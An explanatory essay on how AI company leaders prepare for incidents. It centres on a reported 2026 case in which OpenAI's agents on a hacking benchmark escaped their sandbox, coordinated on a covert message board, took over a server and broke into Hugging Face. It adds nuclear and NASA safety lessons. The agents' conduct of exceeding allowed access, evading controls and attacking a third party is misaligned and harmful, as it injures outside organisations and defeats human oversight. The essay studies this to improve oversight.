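# How leaders of AI companies prepare for incidents: openness, drills, resources and the authority to stop

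## What does it mean to be prepared for an AI incident, and what do leaders have to do with it?

An AI incident is an event in which developing, testing or using an AI system causes harm or breaches a safety boundary, a limit the developer set on what the system may reach or do. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an engineer might notice an hour before a launch that a colleague has left a safety filter switched off. A company is prepared for such events to the extent that its leaders have decided beforehand who will watch for them and who will choose the response, and have given those people the time, tools and permission to act.

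Perset and Aranda (2024) use a narrower definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They count an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. Under these definitions, an agent that left its test network but caused no harm would be a hazard. The distinction suits governments that want to count harms, but it is less useful to an employee who reads an alert and cannot yet tell whether anyone has been harmed. That is a reason for companies to treat a breached boundary as an incident from the start.

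Harm can also occur before a product exists. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it in any outward-facing system. They therefore want outside auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions, as well as how its models perform. Preparation that covers only released products would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a company's own tests.

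### The stages of an incident

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a four-stage response plan for AI companies: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover (described in Tech Policy Press, 2024). Dividing it into seven stages (prepare, detect, escalate, contain, notify, recover and learn) makes it easier to see when decisions are made, and most of the important ones are made in the first stage.

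To prepare for an incident, staff work out what could go wrong, agree on the signs that should set off a response, and write a playbook that gives each person a role. Most large AI developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. A safety framework doesn't replace a playbook. According to a December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. Leaders decide whether staff write a playbook and try it out.

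**Detect.** A monitoring tool raises an alert, and an on-call responder, the person assigned to answer alerts at that hour, reads it. Leaders have already decided how many people share the night shifts and which activities to monitor. For example, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, the company had for some time used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had concentrated on models doing internal coding work and paid less attention to research workloads.

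**Escalation** means passing a warning to someone with more authority or expertise, under agreed rules. Without rules, a junior engineer has to judge both how dangerous the signal is and whether it is worth waking a superior. On-call staff can also judge wrongly, as they did at OpenAI on June 27, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that they traced an alert to agents moving through the network and concluded that the evaluation could go on. OpenAI has since begun to write triggers graded by severity, which will list the behaviours staff must escalate and the response each level requires.

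To contain an incident involving a released model, the company can block particular users, limit how often anyone may query the model, switch off a feature, or withdraw the model altogether. If the model is still in training or testing, the company can pause or end the run. Tech Policy Press adds that these tools work best when each has a clear owner and decision-maker. Decision rights, a written statement of who may make which decision, are meant to provide this. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now pages staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because they don't have to show that anything is wrong. If a company has already published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy, and the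 company can switch off little or nothing.

The company **notifies** the people it has harmed and, where the law or an agreement requires it, the authorities. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, separates formal reports to an authority from containing and repairing the damage. It warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, and argues that companies respond better if they already have playbooks, tested escalation procedures and outside contacts. This is the considered opinion of the companies concerned, and the Forum offers no measurements to support it, but it is hard to see how a company could find the right person at an affected business at 3 a.m. without having looked beforehand. Near misses often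 fall below the threshold for a formal report, so outsiders may hear of them only if leaders choose to share them.

To **recover**, engineers repair the fault, check that the system works as intended and restart it. Somebody has to approve the restart, and OpenAI lists that approval among the decision rights it is now clarifying. If the manager responsible for the schedule also approves the restart, the safety decision is made by the person who gains most from restarting quickly.

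To **learn** from an incident, staff reconstruct what happened and change what needs changing, which they can do only if the people involved describe their own mistakes. Just culture is a rule of fairness meant to make that possible. Under it, the organisation punishes reckless acts but not honest mistakes. In aviation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines a just culture as one that does not punish front-line staff for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. An employee deciding whether to admit a mistake has to guess whether it will count as honest or reckless, and will probably guess from how managers treated the last person who admitted one.

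### Where the idea of safety culture came from

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry and means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in practice. On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during an electrical test. That September, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave its first account in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The planners had treated the test as purely electrical, so its implications for reactor safety received little attention, and station staff authorised it without formal approval from the plant's own safety group. INSAG concluded that one senior member of the operating staff should have complete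 authority over the plant's safety, and that formal procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture".

INSAG later corrected part of this account, in which Soviet experts had blamed the operators almost entirely. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gave more weight to the reactor's design and established that several supposed violations had broken no rule. INSAG still faulted the operators on one point that matters for any team running a risky experiment. When they could not return the reactor to the planned 700 megawatts of thermal power, they "did not stop and think", but changed the test on the spot and went ahead at 200 megawatts.

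The correction also moved responsibility to more senior people and earlier failures. In 1975 an accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad pointed to weaknesses in the design. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant, in Lithuania, discovered that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could at first increase the reaction. Nobody corrected the rods after this near miss, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident. INSAG concluded that safety culture had been deficient among designers, operators and regulators throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, and that the dedication it requires comes primarily from the attitudes of managers.

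Between these two accounts, INSAG tried to make the idea usable in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4. The report defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make it an overriding priority that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". This definition covers structures as well as attitudes. The report also assigns duties at three levels.

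Policy makers, including legislators and the heads of companies, come first. Corporate leaders should state publicly that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary. They should draw clear lines of authority, set up an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and provide enough experienced staff to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure".

Managers turn that policy into working conditions. They write down each person's responsibilities and check them for gaps and overlaps. They do not base rewards on output alone. They follow what is known as a "just culture" approach to errors, treating them mainly as experience others can learn from. They discipline gross negligence and repeated failings but avoid sanctions that would lead people to hide mistakes.

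INSAG asked individuals for a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before starting a task, a worker should ask what could go wrong and what to do if it does. When a problem arises, the worker should stop, think and get help if necessary, and should report unusual results as well as routine ones.

INSAG expected every organisation to say that it already did all this, so it included questions that an organisation could not answer by citing its policies. Can anyone name a promotion that depended on a candidate's attitude to safety? How often do production demands interfere with scheduled training? When a safety concern delays a start-up, do managers use the delay to show that safety comes first?

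The 1991 report has limits as evidence. INSAG admitted there was no consensus on what "safety culture" meant, and it offered its members' common view without comparing accident rates at plants that did and did not meet its description. The idea has nonetheless spread well beyond reactors. The IAEA kept the definition in a 2016 standard but replaced "nuclear plant safety" with "protection and safety", according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary of radiological protection. Brundage and colleagues say auditors of AI companies should periodically assess safety culture, among other things. INSAG's point that good procedures are insufficient if people follow them mechanically applies especially to AI, because OpenAI concluded after the break-in that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. No procedure will fully cover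 such a case, so the outcome depends on what the person on duty does.

### The same alert at two companies

Two hypothetical AI companies, Alder and Birch, have the same written plan. An on-call responder who receives a severe alert has 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they pause the training run and phone the head of safety. At 2 a.m., both companies receive an alert that a model in training has sent requests to a computer outside the company's network. The cause might be a harmless configuration error, but by 2:30 neither responder can tell whether it is.

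Alder's responder is alone on the shift and has already worked a full day. He has never paused a run, and he isn't sure the command works on one this large. He remembers that when a colleague paused a run over a false alarm in the spring, the chief executive asked in front of the whole company who had lost them a day. The plan gives him the authority to pause, but the research director, who is asleep, has told the team to "check with me first" on anything that affects the schedule. He posts a message in the team's channel, marks the alert as under investigation, and watches the screen until people start to reply at nine.

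At 2:10, Birch's responder calls the second person on her shift. In a drill a month earlier, the two of them paused a run and found that the pause command failed on one cluster of machines. Engineers have since fixed the problem. She too knows of a colleague who stopped a run over a false alarm. The chief executive thanked him by name and asked the team to make the alert more precise. At 2:30, the responder pauses the run and calls the head of safety.

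If the cause was a configuration error, Birch has lost a night of computing and Alder has lost nothing, so Alder looks better managed based on that one night. Its staff may even conclude that waiting was sound judgement. But if the model really was reaching outside the network, Alder has given it six and a half more hours. Both responders acted on the same information at 2:30, and neither could know which case they were in, so the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the decision. A leader who judges responders by outcomes will punish the Birch responder if the cause was a configuration error, which will teach the next responder to wait.

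The two companies differ in four things that their leaders control: norms, practice, authority and resources. Norms are what staff expect to happen to someone who raises a doubt or stops work, and the chief executives set them by how they reacted to earlier false alarms. A practice drill showed Birch's staff that a command was broken while the fault was still harmless. Alder granted the authority to act at that hour in a written policy, but the research director took it back in conversation. The resources are a second person on the shift, engineers with time to repair the command, and computing time that the company is willing to lose.

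These four depend on one another. A responder with full authority but no practice may not know how to use it, and a well-drilled team may not get to use its training if the only member on duty is exhausted. They also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. A board member can ask for the shift roster, the record of the last drill and the list of decision rights. Norms are harder to inspect because they show in what people do when stopping would mean giving something up, and scholars still dispute whether leaders can shape them deliberately.

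## What warnings did OpenAI have before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI staff noticed that something was wrong at least three times before the break-in. In late May 2026, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, on-call staff investigated an alert, and on July 5, incident responders found that agents had taken control of a server. Work continued after the first two warnings and stopped for about two days after the third. Public discussion has mostly concerned the agents. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake because words such as "rogue" draw attention away from managers' decisions.

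The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no connection to the internet, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible. When OpenAI checked after the break-in, it found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Checking beforehand which tasks had never been solved would probably have taken little effort.

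### Late May to July 7

In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that was meant to supply them with software packages. Around May 26, according to OpenAI, "an internal team" saw an agent using the server as a message board, and also saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board in early July.

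If any breached safety boundary counts as an AI incident, OpenAI had one more than six weeks before the break-in. The team may have taken it for ordinary reward hacking, in which a model in training finds an unintended way to score well. This happens often, and OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem across the field. If OpenAI had required anyone who saw a model cross a network boundary to report it to a named person outside the team, even when the team thought it harmless, that person could have compared the sighting with the next one. Training need not have stopped because of the report.

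The next warning came on Saturday, June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. On-call staff traced the scan to agents taking ExploitGym and found that the agents were also using a message board and moving through the network. The staff advised that the run could continue. They apparently did not discover that agents had gained administrator control of the software server the day before. The agents kept that control until July 4.

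OpenAI does not say whether the staff on duty that Saturday knew about the sighting in May. Knowing would have mattered a good deal, because a single odd message board looks like a quirk of one run, but a second one a month later, in a different kind of work, suggests that the models have developed a tendency to behave this way. The staff were also deciding only whether to stop this run, and nobody seems to have asked who else needed to know. A rule could have settled that by requiring staff to call the alignment team (the researchers who study whether models do what their developers intend) whenever agents coordinate without permission, whether or not the run continues.

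Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in. The runs that led to it did not start until July 7, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by the evaluator METR and the non-profit Redwood Research. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to hold back all evaluations of this kind until someone could explain what the agents had been doing.

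It had a chance to do that a week later. On July 4 the agents used the software server so heavily that it failed, and on July 5 another alert brought in the incident responders, who found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, kept its contents for investigation and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running less than six hours after they opened the incident. On July 6 OpenAI told the server software's developer about the flaw the agents had used, and on July 7 the cyber evaluations resumed.

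Leaders knew about this warning, but they did not know that agents had been sharing notes for weeks. OpenAI states that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although two groups of staff had by then seen agents using a message board. The leaders saw the problem as a software flaw and had it repaired. If they had known about the notes, they would have had reason to ask what the models had learned from them, because some of the models had been in training during those weeks. OpenAI later found that one of these was the research model whose agents set up a new message board on July 8. Repairing the server did not undo anything the models had learned, and agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart.

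On July 7, OpenAI lacked a rule for restarting evaluations. Before an evaluation resumes, the person who approves it should have read every earlier alert about the same system and should be able to explain both which flaw the agents used and why they behaved as they did. That would have taken longer than six hours, perhaps weeks, and might have delayed test results for a model that OpenAI wanted to release.

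OpenAI staff spotted the activity in May and again in June. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) is therefore slightly off when it lists late May, June 27 and July 5 as chances to spot the activity that OpenAI missed. Better monitoring would not by itself have helped staff pass on what they already knew.

### The break-in and the week after it

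The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11 and continued the attack until July 13 without anyone at OpenAI knowing. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They gained administrator-level access to several parts of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours after they were first able to run their own code on one of its machines. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

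On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to find out whether the attackers had reached any of its data. That was a sensible question, and most large customers probably asked it, but OpenAI also had reason to check its own agents. It was running thousands of them on hacking tasks, it had seen agents take over one of its own servers two weeks earlier, and the platform attacked was full of AI datasets. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI considered whether the company was the source. A useful rule for developers that test hacking agents would be to search their own agents' activity whenever a business they deal with reports an automated attack.

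The attack on Hugging Face had already ended by then, so the oversight did not prolong it, but it did leave the evaluations running. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, shortly after five on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI does not explain the delay. The 30-minute limit it has since adopted for its most severe alerts could have ended the runs some five hours sooner.

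The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, the second on Independence Day weekend. That may be chance, as automated tests run every day of the week. The technical report does not cover how many people were on duty on those three days or how experienced they were, but OpenAI's leaders could check the rosters and disclose this.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had found the name of OpenAI's software server in its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had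 gone about a week without knowing what its agents had done.

Shutting the research model down took longer than finding the connection. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on July 29 they found another version still in light use and shut it down. A leader who wants to know whether a company could stop a model in an emergency might start by asking for a list of every running copy.

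### The warning that reached executives

In each of these cases leaders lacked information that somebody below them had, but one warning reportedly did reach top executives. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, two employees emailed them months before the break-in because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI responded to the story by saying that it is committed to safety and acts promptly when people report problems.

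The New York Times saw the messages but has not published them in full, so it is hard to say how specific the warning was. The warning is consistent with OpenAI's remark in the technical report that its monitoring had concentrated on coding work, but that remark is general, came a month before the story and does not mention the employees. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who recall staff raising earlier concerns about OpenAI's security practices, before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Most fast-growing companies have employees who think security deserves more attention, so such general complaints are weak evidence of what was likely to happen in July. The emails are stronger evidence because they named the activity that later went wrong.

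The two employees' concern had already gone as high as it could within management, so better escalation would not have helped. They needed an answer from somebody who was not responsible for the release date. A company could require such a person to reply in writing to any written safety concern about a test, and to copy the board's safety committee if the reply is no. OpenAI has such a committee, the Safety and Security Committee, but whether it saw the emails is not publicly known.

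### How much of this is hindsight?

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias affects some of these criticisms much more than others.

Hindsight probably affects the earliest warning most. In September 2026 an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face on May 13, nearly two months before the break-in. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, he calls OpenAI's failure to notice this a missed opportunity. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of that day, and neither the company nor the researchers found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack. Wiedermann-Moeller knew which company to look at and what its agents later did. In May,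 an employee would have had to find the same traces in an enormous amount of agent activity without knowing that they mattered. OpenAI's investigators later reviewed millions of records of model activity, but by then they also knew what to look for. The May 13 traces are therefore weak evidence of negligence, though they are a good reason to monitor agents automatically.

June 27 is harder to judge. In the responders' favour, ExploitGym is a hacking test, so signs of hacking are expected during it, and they may have closed many similar alerts that turned out to be false alarms. The assumption that a test stays inside its sandbox was also common in the industry. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the break-in, that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. But Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for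 the research group Epoch AI, that expert assessments and benchmark results had already led analysts to expect that leading models could carry out an attack like this one.

The on-call staff established that same day that agents were communicating through a channel they were not supposed to have and moving through a network they were not supposed to explore, but word of this did not reach the leaders who later approved the restart. It seems fairer to criticise the staff for this than for failing to foresee an attack on another company, and the criticism would stand even if the run had turned out to be harmless. The same goes for the team in late May, which saw agents on the internet when OpenAI's rules said they should not be there. In both cases, part of the fault lies higher up, because OpenAI had not told its staff which behaviours they must report.

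OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Claims Journal reports that the company has also said they *should* have, which is an admission of a mistake and not only that another outcome was possible.

We can't judge the staff properly without knowing what they were thinking, and there is almost no information about that. The technical report gives the agents' actions to the minute, but covers the decision of June 27 in one sentence, without a reason. The kind of account that hospitals and airlines try to write would include how many similar alerts the team had handled that month, what its instructions said about severity, and whether the people on duty believed they could stop a test that was holding up a product release. METR could not provide this information because its review excluded the earlier events in training and OpenAI's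 handling of the incident. Staff may now be less willing to provide it themselves, because OpenAI has since dismissed two researchers who worked on its investigation. OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on handling information, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a letter in which the two researchers and a third colleague describe current employees as "afraid to speak".

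### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan when these events happened. The company does not say whether anyone used the plan in May or June. In August, it announced that it was adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. Around the same time, it paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

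Its central element is the list of severity-based triggers, which OpenAI says will include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to get past another company's security. The first two describe what staff saw in late May and on June 27. If the list had been in force then, neither group would have had to decide whether what they saw was worth mentioning. This is an improvement on relying on the judgement of whoever is on duty.

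The protocol will also cover how reports are handled. An employee's observation will go through the same process as an automated alert. This would have fit the situation in May, because OpenAI says the team observed the activity and doesn't mention an alert. The company will also specify which teams must take part in a response. On July 5 that could have brought in someone from alignment, who would have been more likely than a security engineer to ask why so many agents were behaving alike. OpenAI is also clarifying who has the authority to order pauses and restarts, cut off systems and notify affected companies. If someone with access to all the earlier alerts had held the authority to approve restarts, the evaluations might not have resumed on July 7.

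Much of this was still a plan in August. OpenAI wrote that it was "developing" the triggers and "will" identify the teams, but gave no date for finishing either. It also didn't mention practice drills in the protocol, so people may use the new triggers for the first time in a real incident.

Alongside the protocol, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. It estimates that the current system, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time, since responders on July 19 needed five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. But this is the company's own estimate, and its engineers knew the details of the attack when they expanded the system, so it doesn't show that the monitors would catch a different kind of misbehaviour as early. OpenAI also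 had much more than a day's notice in practice. By July 11, staff had known about the message board for two weeks, or more than six weeks counting from the first sighting.

None of these changes deals with the emails. The triggers and the monitoring would alert people with the authority to act on a problem, but the two employees had already taken their concerns to such people. The protocol has no provision for an executive who hears a concern and decides that the release date matters more.

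## Why do employees report problems or keep quiet?

An employee who reports a problem takes a personal risk immediately, while any benefit comes later and goes mostly to other people. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people in industries such as finance, consulting and media. Of these, 85% recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Some feared that colleagues would see them as complainers, and others expected speaking up to change nothing.

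Employees who keep quiet because they fear punishment need a different remedy from those who think speaking up is pointless. A company can keep its promise not to punish anyone for raising concerns and still teach staff that raising them changes nothing. OpenAI's executives may have taught staff this when they told two employees who were worried about monitoring that the tests had to go ahead quickly.

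### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors and raise doubts without being punished or humiliated. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies organisations, came to the idea when her study of medication errors in hospitals, such as wrong doses, produced a result that looked like a mistake. She had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors.

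In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson compared eight units in two hospitals. For six months, trained investigators visited the units, read patients' charts and asked staff about errors. They found from roughly 2 to 24 errors per thousand patient-days, depending on the unit. Staff also answered a questionnaire about their manager and colleagues. Units with better leadership scores had more recorded errors.

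Edmondson suspected that staff in these units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. To check this, a second researcher observed the units and interviewed staff without having seen the error counts or the questionnaire results. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. Nurses in the open units treated errors as a normal hazard of complicated work, while those in the other units expected blame. However, eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson came up with her explanation only after seeing the surprising result. She also could not count errors that nobody had mentioned or written down.

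Edmondson tested the idea on a larger scale in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer. More than 400 employees rated statements such as whether their team held mistakes against people. They also described how often their team engaged in learning behavior, such as asking for help, seeking criticism and discussing errors. Managers and others outside each team rated its work, so the results did not depend only on members' opinions of their own team. Teams with more psychological safety learned more, and teams that learned more got better ratings. A team's confidence that it could do its job did not predict learning once Edmondson had accounted for psychological safety. Teams felt safer when their leader coached them and the company gave them the information and resources they needed.

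Later studies mostly agree. *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Psychological safety correlated at about 0.6 with individuals' learning behaviour and about 0.4 with their task performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are large for workplace research, but most of the underlying studies used surveys taken at one time. The same person often rated both the team's safety and its learning, which can inflate the correlations because someone who is happy at work tends to rate everything highly. *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough* (Sanner and Bunderson, 2015) found larger benefits where the work depends heavily on knowledge and learning, which describes AI research fairly well.

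Psychological safety is a property of a team, so it can vary within an AI company. An on-call responder may readily tell a teammate about a mistyped command but not tell the executive whose launch it could delay. A company-wide average on a staff survey can hide that difference, so leaders should ask staff separately how safe they feel reporting problems to each level of management.

### What a rise in reports means

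Suppose staff at an AI company report 40 problems in one quarter and 80 in the next. If 200 problems occurred in each quarter, the share that staff reported has doubled from 20% to 40%, which is good news. If the share stayed at 20%, the number of problems has doubled from 200 to 400. A leader can't tell from the count of reports alone which of these happened. A leader who rewards teams for a low count will probably get one, because staff can always lower it by reporting fewer problems.

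To tell the two cases apart, the company needs a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) used medical claims as the second count for 38 construction companies and compared them with the injuries the companies had recorded for the US workplace safety regulator. Companies with a poor safety climate, where employees thought management gave safety a low priority, had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% at companies with a good climate. A regulator who relied on the companies' own records could therefore have mistaken a dangerous company for a safe one.

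AI companies can make this comparison more easily than builders can, because they already keep logs of what their models do. Each month, reviewers could take a random sample of agent activity, count how often an agent crossed a boundary, and check what share of those cases staff had reported. A rising share would be good news even if the total also rose. The sample needs to include work that nobody has flagged, because reviewing existing alerts would reveal only what the company already knows.

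### Do leaders make a difference?

Most studies link leadership to safety, though the link is weaker than management books tend to suggest. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier research and found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its later injuries. Climate could therefore statistically account for about 6% of the differences in injuries (the square of the correlation). Of the attitudes they examined, employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most consistently.

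The same paper also found that injuries predicted later safety climate (a correlation of about −0.29) slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. This weakens the case for crediting leaders with preventing accidents. Employees who have just seen a colleague hurt will rate management's commitment lower, so some of the apparent effect of culture on accidents comes from accidents changing survey answers.

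Clarke (2013), in *Safety Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that inspiring leadership was linked mainly to staff volunteering for safety work and raising concerns, while watching closely for errors and correcting them was linked to staff following the rules. An AI company needs both kinds of leadership, because a responder has to pause a run when the rule requires it and report anything odd that no rule covers. Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, drew on 203 samples with about 186,000 workers and found that a supportive environment was the workplace resource most consistently linked to safety across industries.

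*Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance* (Van Dyck, Frese and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 65 Dutch organisations, and then 47 German ones, on how they deal with errors. Firms where people talked about errors, analysed them and corrected them quickly did better financially. That doesn't prove that openness improves financial results, since a profitable firm can more easily be relaxed about mistakes.

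Experiments give firmer evidence, but there are few. In *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar asked workers at a maintenance centre every week what their supervisors had recently talked to them about. Some supervisors then received feedback on how often they had discussed safety, and their own managers saw the figures. Those supervisors began to discuss safety more often, and minor injuries in their groups fell, while the comparison groups did not change. The result suggests that supervisors' habits affect safety and that managers can change those habits within months.

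Even this evidence comes from frequent, usually minor injuries, and a company that prevents those well can still be bad at preventing disasters. On April 20, 2010, executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people. The most serious AI incidents are more like that explosion than like common minor injuries, so good staff survey results probably give leaders little information about the worst risks.

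### How people stop seeing a warning

Employees also fail to report problems they have come to see as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group sees something that breaks its expectations, finds a reason to accept it, and then treats it as normal, so the next, slightly larger departure looks small.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They calculated that the rings had enough safety margin to tolerate it. When later flights brought more damage, NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, repeatedly widened the range of damage they considered acceptable, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that they were right.

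On January 27, 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch if the joints were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers attacked the evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to talk among themselves. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

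Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that years of small, documented decisions had made the damage look routine. She rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Critics can point out that the engineers saw the danger that night and said so. But the engineers had to persuade people who had learned to regard O-ring damage as normal and who wanted numbers, when their evidence was mainly a worrying pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who gave the final approval had never heard about the engineers' objection. After two of the engineers described the argument to the commission, Thiokol moved them to lesser roles, then restored one of them under pressure from Congress. Thiokol employees deciding whether to speak frankly in the future will have noticed both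 the demotions and the reinstatement.

NASA repeated much of this 17 years later. On January 16, 2003, insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The tank was not supposed to shed foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) found that it had done so on more than 80% of the flights with usable photographs. NASA had gradually come to treat foam damage as a maintenance matter. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for images of the wing, but managers obtained none. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling this the wrong answer and reminding his colleagues of posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He didn't send it because, he later said, he hadn't wanted to go over his superiors' heads. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts aboard.

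The Board noted that managers required engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. The posters did not change that. Rocha also seems to have stayed silent out of deference more than fear of dismissal, and a promise not to punish people would not have removed that deference. He might have spoken up if a manager had asked each engineer in turn for their worst fear about the wing.

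AI companies could come to treat reward hacking as routine, as NASA did with foam strikes on the space shuttle, and the OpenAI team of late May 2026 may already have seen it that way. A company can guard against this by writing down, before a test begins, which behaviour it will not accept. Relaxing that limit should then require the agreement of someone outside the project, who hasn't seen the earlier exceptions accumulate.

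### A system that rewards people for reporting

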